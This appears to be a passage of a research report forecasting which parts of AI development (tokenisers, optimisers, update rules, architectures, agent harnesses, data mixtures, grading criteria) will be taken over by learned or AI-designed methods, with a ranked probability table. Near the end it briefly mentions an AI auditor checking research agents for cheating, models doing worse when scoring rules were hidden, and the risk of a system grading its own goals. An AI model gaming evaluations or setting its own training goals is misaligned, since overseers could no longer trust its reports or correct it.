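| Cuts at spaces and similar characters | 0.726 | 57.1% | 200 billion bytes |
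| Learned, one level | 0.728 | 56.2% | 100 billion bytes |
| Learned, two levels | 0.715 | 58.2% | 30 billion bytes |

All three byte-level models started behind BPE and overtook it as training went on. But one level of learned cutting ended up no better than cutting at spaces, a simple hand-written rule, so most of the final gain came from the second level. Learned cutting helps more in Chinese, which has no spaces. The two-level model scored 66.3% on a Chinese reasoning test, compared with 59.9% for BPE.

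Simpler byte-level designs have done worse. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) grouped bytes into fixed sets of four and trained on 10 billion bytes, using about 6 × 10^18 operations. Their byte model predicted text 5.2% worse than the matching BPE model, although the gap had more than halved since the first 2 billion bytes. They also found that such a comparison can easily go wrong. When they tested the BPE model on longer passages than it had trained on, its score on computer code worsened from 0.600 to 0.843 bits per byte, enough to make the byte model appear better.

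Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained byte models whose main design does not group bytes. These models predicted text better than models with a tokeniser when both had the same number of weights, but worse when both used the same training compute. They were far better at manipulating the letters in words, scoring 99.9% at the largest size, compared with 80.8% for the model with a tokeniser.

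Shorter chunks may work better as training compute increases. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 models with adjustable chunk lengths and found that the best average length shrank as compute grew. However, their largest training run used 2 × 10^21 operations, and leading models use more than ten thousand times as many.

No leading model is known to learn the units it splits text into. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues wrote in *Bolmo* (December 2025) that all of them relied on subword tokens, and Maliyawala and Lisal still call BPE, a subword method, the default a year later. Minixhofer and colleagues blame cost, because a byte model trained from scratch has to match every other improvement the big developers make in the meantime. They instead converted an existing model to bytes for less than 1% of a typical training budget, and the result came close to the original on standard tests.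 If that works for larger models, a developer could try learned units without risking a whole training run on them.

### Optimisers

Training calculates a *gradient* for each weight, which measures how the error would respond to a small change in that weight. The optimiser is the formula that turns these gradients into changes to the weights. People designed both AdamW and the newer Muon. AdamW scales each weight's change according to the recent size of its gradients. Muon treats each grid of weights as a whole and evens out its change across different directions.

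A learned optimiser puts a small network in place of the formula. In one common design, the network takes a few numbers about a weight, such as its current gradient and its average recent gradient, and produces a direction d and a magnitude m. The program then subtracts

0.001 × d × e^(0.001 × m)

from the weight. An outer process called *meta-training* adjusts the small network so that the models it trains end up with lower error.

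Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, meta-trained an optimiser on four sets of images, 8 pixels across, in under seven hours on one Nvidia H100. The learned optimiser then trained language models with 30 million and 124 million weights to a lower error than either of the hand-designed optimisers AdamW and Muon. The 124-million-weight run took about 2 × 10^18 operations. In a run with 1.3 billion weights and about 8 × 10^19 operations, Muon did better than the learned optimiser.

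That reversal is a bad sign for using the learned optimiser on a model hundreds of times larger. But seven hours of meta-training is very little, and Huang and colleagues have not tried it on a large scale. The obstacle may be that nobody with a big budget has taken an interest, as was perhaps the case in weather forecasting. Tuning an ordinary optimiser also takes substantial compute. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports 0.87 processor-hours to meta-train its optimiser, and 7.52 to find good settings for AdamW on a single task.

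The best learned optimisers also contain a lot of human design. The one that beat Muon has Muon's treatment of weight matrices built in, and it began its meta-training by imitating Muon's weight updates. Its predecessor, described in *Celo2* (2026), had the same built-in step and practically tied with Muon in an earlier test.

Muon is replacing AdamW as the optimiser for leading models, but both are designed by hand. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls AdamW the standard but reports that Muon is about twice as compute-efficient in large-scale training. Developers have used Muon to train several leading open models, including Kimi K2 and, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4.

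### Reinforcement-learning update rules

The update rule determines how a program's behaviour changes after it receives a reward. A simple rule makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. Published methods for training language models use refinements of that idea.

In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained a network to act as the learning rule. As many copies of a game-playing program learn different games, the network determines which way each copy adjusts its choices and predictions. Meta-training then adjusts the network so that the programs earn more reward. Finding the rule took about 600 million steps of play in each of 57 Atari games, roughly three ordinary training runs per game. The rule led the programs to make predictions that nobody had specified, such as whether a large reward was coming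 soon.

The rule, Disco57, beat the hand-designed rules on the Atari games, with a score of 13.86 on a scale where a human tester scores 1 (*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026)). The rule had been trained on Atari games, so its success in unfamiliar games, including NetHack, is better evidence. A version trained on 103 environments did even better.

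This is the clearest success for a learned method among the four training components, but the result comes from games. Language models receive rewards differently, often only once at the end of a long answer. No developer of a leading model has reported using a discovered rule.

### Architectures

The Transformer's designers decided how information moves between words, and researchers have been modifying their design ever since. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, for example, people chose both the types of layer and their ratio. The model has three Gated DeltaNet layers, which need less computation, for every layer of standard attention, according to Wang and colleagues.

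In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents propose new layers, write the code, train small models and analyse the results. After 1,773 experiments, which took 20,000 GPU-hours according to the first version of the paper, the system had found 105 designs that beat the best existing ones of their kind. The best design's improvement over DeltaNet, an ancestor of Qwen's layer, was nearly three times that of Mamba2, a well-known human design. All of these designs belong to one family of low-compute attention layers, so the result does not show that an agent can improve on the mixtures in leading models. A design's advantage can also grow or vanish with scale, as the LSTM and Transformer experiments showed.

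Automated search for new architectures doesn't always help. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) separated the effect of new architectures from that of better settings in 3,106 experiments. Architecture accounted for 81% of the improvement on ordinary text. On molecules written as strings of letters, changing the architecture made results worse, and tuning the settings was enough. Transformers and their variants remain the default, and no leading model is known to use a main layer that an AI system designed.

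### Prompts and control code

An agent's *harness* is the program around its language model. It passes the model's requests to tools, controls how much of the history the model sees, enforces permissions and stops the run. *HARBOR* (2026) cites an audit estimating that the harness makes up 98.4% of the code in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and reports that teams tune such code by hand.

Automatic methods first improved single prompts, then the order of an agent's steps, and now whole harnesses. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes Meta-Harness, in which a coding agent reads earlier versions of the harness, their scores and records of what went wrong, then writes a new version without changing the language model inside it.

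The changes are often mundane. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) started from a simple hand-written harness for fixing software bugs. The improved version warned the model when it was running out of time, caught empty submissions, prompted an extra check of function names and recovered the edits if the submitted file was faulty. An experienced engineer could have written all of this, but only after reading many failed runs.

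*HarnessFlow* (2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search, the method Go programs relied on, to choose which harness to improve next. Across six benchmarks, its harnesses scored 10.89 percentage points higher than a plain one and 3.95 higher than Meta-Harness's, and they cost less to run than every hand-engineered harness in the comparison. The lead over a plain harness overstates the advantage over a good engineer's work. *Turbo Harness* (2026) trains a language model to adapt the harness to each task, and its average success rate on four benchmarks was 56.1%, compared with 50.2% for Meta-Harness. It combines the two ways of replacing human design, because trained weights write the code.

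These gains may not carry over to new tasks. *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites a study that found only limited improvement on tasks outside the search. *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) cites another study in which better harnesses made agents more reliable, but the agents still did not consistently solve the hardest tasks.

Better models also make some of this code unnecessary. In a rare measurement of this effect, *TasteVal* tested a special harness that forced Claude Opus 5.0 to think for longer between experiments. The harness made the model about 1.38 times as efficient, though the uncertainty range includes no gain. At the recent pace of improvement, that equals 1.4 months of progress in models. The next model, Opus 5.5, did at least as well in the standard harness, and the old model with the special harness cost 42% more to run.

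As models improve, developers will probably remove the advice in a harness before they remove the permissions. A model that always checks function names doesn't need a reminder to do so, but an owner may want a rule that stops an agent from deleting files, however good the model becomes.

### Can AI systems choose the right experiments?

Anyone looking for a better optimiser or architecture has to decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* compares an AI system's choices with an expert's, which few of the studies above do. In each of its eight tasks, such as choosing training data or training a small language model, a model or a person proposes experiments, and a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. Models and people each get up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 processor.

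The developers recruited 24 experts, had at least two of them attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model counts as twice as efficient. Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with an uncertainty range from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

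This is strong evidence that AI systems can already do the routine part of designing AI, but much weaker evidence that they can invent something like Muon. The developers labelled 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found no component that was new to the literature. About 1,600 other experiments from the best runs contained none either. The experts also invented nothing in their 40 hours, so the test may be too short for invention. But the timing of some past changeovers depended on new designs such as NNUE and AlphaFold 2, and a system that only recombines known parts might not have found them.

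The two measures of progress in *TasteVal* also lead to very different forecasts. The models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, and at that rate it would be 256 times higher after two years. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, which would make them about three times higher over the same period. Efficiency matters for tuning a harness or a data mixture to a known standard, but final scores matter more for trying to beat the best existing optimiser.

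The tasks were also tidier than real research. When the developers hid the scoring method in four of them, the efficiency of two models fell by half or more, though four tasks are too few to measure the drop precisely. Models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck, and one of the strongest models rarely repeated an experiment to check. That weakness would hinder the search for an optimiser, where a small lead at one scale can disappear at the next.

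### A ranked forecast

The table ranks the seven parts mainly by the signs that preceded past switches to learned methods. The most important sign is whether a learned or automatically written component already improves a system that people designed. The probabilities are rough judgements. A "top-ten model" is one of the ten highest on Artificial Analysis's main index, or one of the ten highest open-weight models where an entry is marked "open".

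| Part | Signs so far | What would have to happen by the end of 2028 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and control code | Automatic edits already improve hand-written harnesses | A developer of a top-ten model says that automated search chose most of the prompts and control code in its main agent | 80% |
| Data mixture | Small trial runs already guide people's choices | The technical report for a top-ten open model says that a fitted formula or an AI agent set the proportions without manual changes | 55% |
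| Tokeniser | Learned units overtake BPE as data grows; BPE itself has changed little | A top-ten open model reads bytes and learns where to divide them | 35% |
| Architecture | Searched layers beat human ones in small models; human designs are still improving | A top-ten open model uses a main layer that its developers credit to an AI system | 35% |
| Optimiser | Learned optimisers win in small models and lose in larger ones; Muon is a recent improvement | A top-ten open model trains most of its weights with a learned or AI-discovered optimiser | 25% |
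| Update rule | A clear win in games, but no comparable test in language models | A top-ten open model trains with a rule that meta-learning or an AI system discovered | 20% |
| Grading criteria | Models apply criteria that people wrote | A developer of a top-ten model lets an AI system set its main training goals without human approval | 5% |

The data mixture ranks second because it is easy to change. Maliyawala and Lisal's mixture, for example, was 85% educational web pages, 10% code and 5% mathematics. A developer can train many small models on different proportions, fit a formula to their errors and use the mixture with the lowest predicted error. Nothing else in the system has to change, as was the case when neural networks were first used in speech recognisers. A new tokeniser affects almost everything, including how companies charge for text, so it ranks lower despite having the most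 convincing curves.

### The case against this ranking

The past signs come from changeovers in which people built the new method, and each field had its own researchers, data and budget. AI systems that run experiments could work on every part at once. The order would then depend on how quickly a computer can test a change, which favours the optimiser and the architecture over the tokeniser, since trying a new formula takes a few lines of code and converting a model to bytes is a large project. Most of the probabilities would also rise or fall together. If AI research agents improve as fast as their efficiency suggests, five of the seven parts might change within the same year, and 20% for the update rule would be much too low. Recent forecasts have mostly predicted slower AI progress than occurred, which makes this possibility harder to dismiss.

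The ranking persists because some parts cost much more than others to test at full scale. An agent can try thousands of optimisers on small models, but the best one must then be tested in a run that may cost many millions of dollars. Huang and colleagues' optimiser lost its lead when model size increased tenfold. A faulty harness, by contrast, costs little to find and can be replaced the same day.

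Grading criteria are different because all the other searches need the scores they supply. *HarnessFlow* works only where an automatic grader exists. Without one, the standard is usually human opinion, and a machine cannot score better than the standard it is measured against. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for agreement among the researchers. Training may not close that gap. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one of its developers doubted that training on one hard-to-check research test would carry over easily to others.

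Even a model that matched the researchers perfectly would only have learned to predict their criteria. Somebody would still have to decide whether those criteria were right. People have reasons to keep that decision, because if a system set its own goals and graded its own work, nobody could notice when it started to reward the wrong thing. *TasteVal* used an AI auditor to look for cheating, but its developers wrote the rules and confirmed every accusation.
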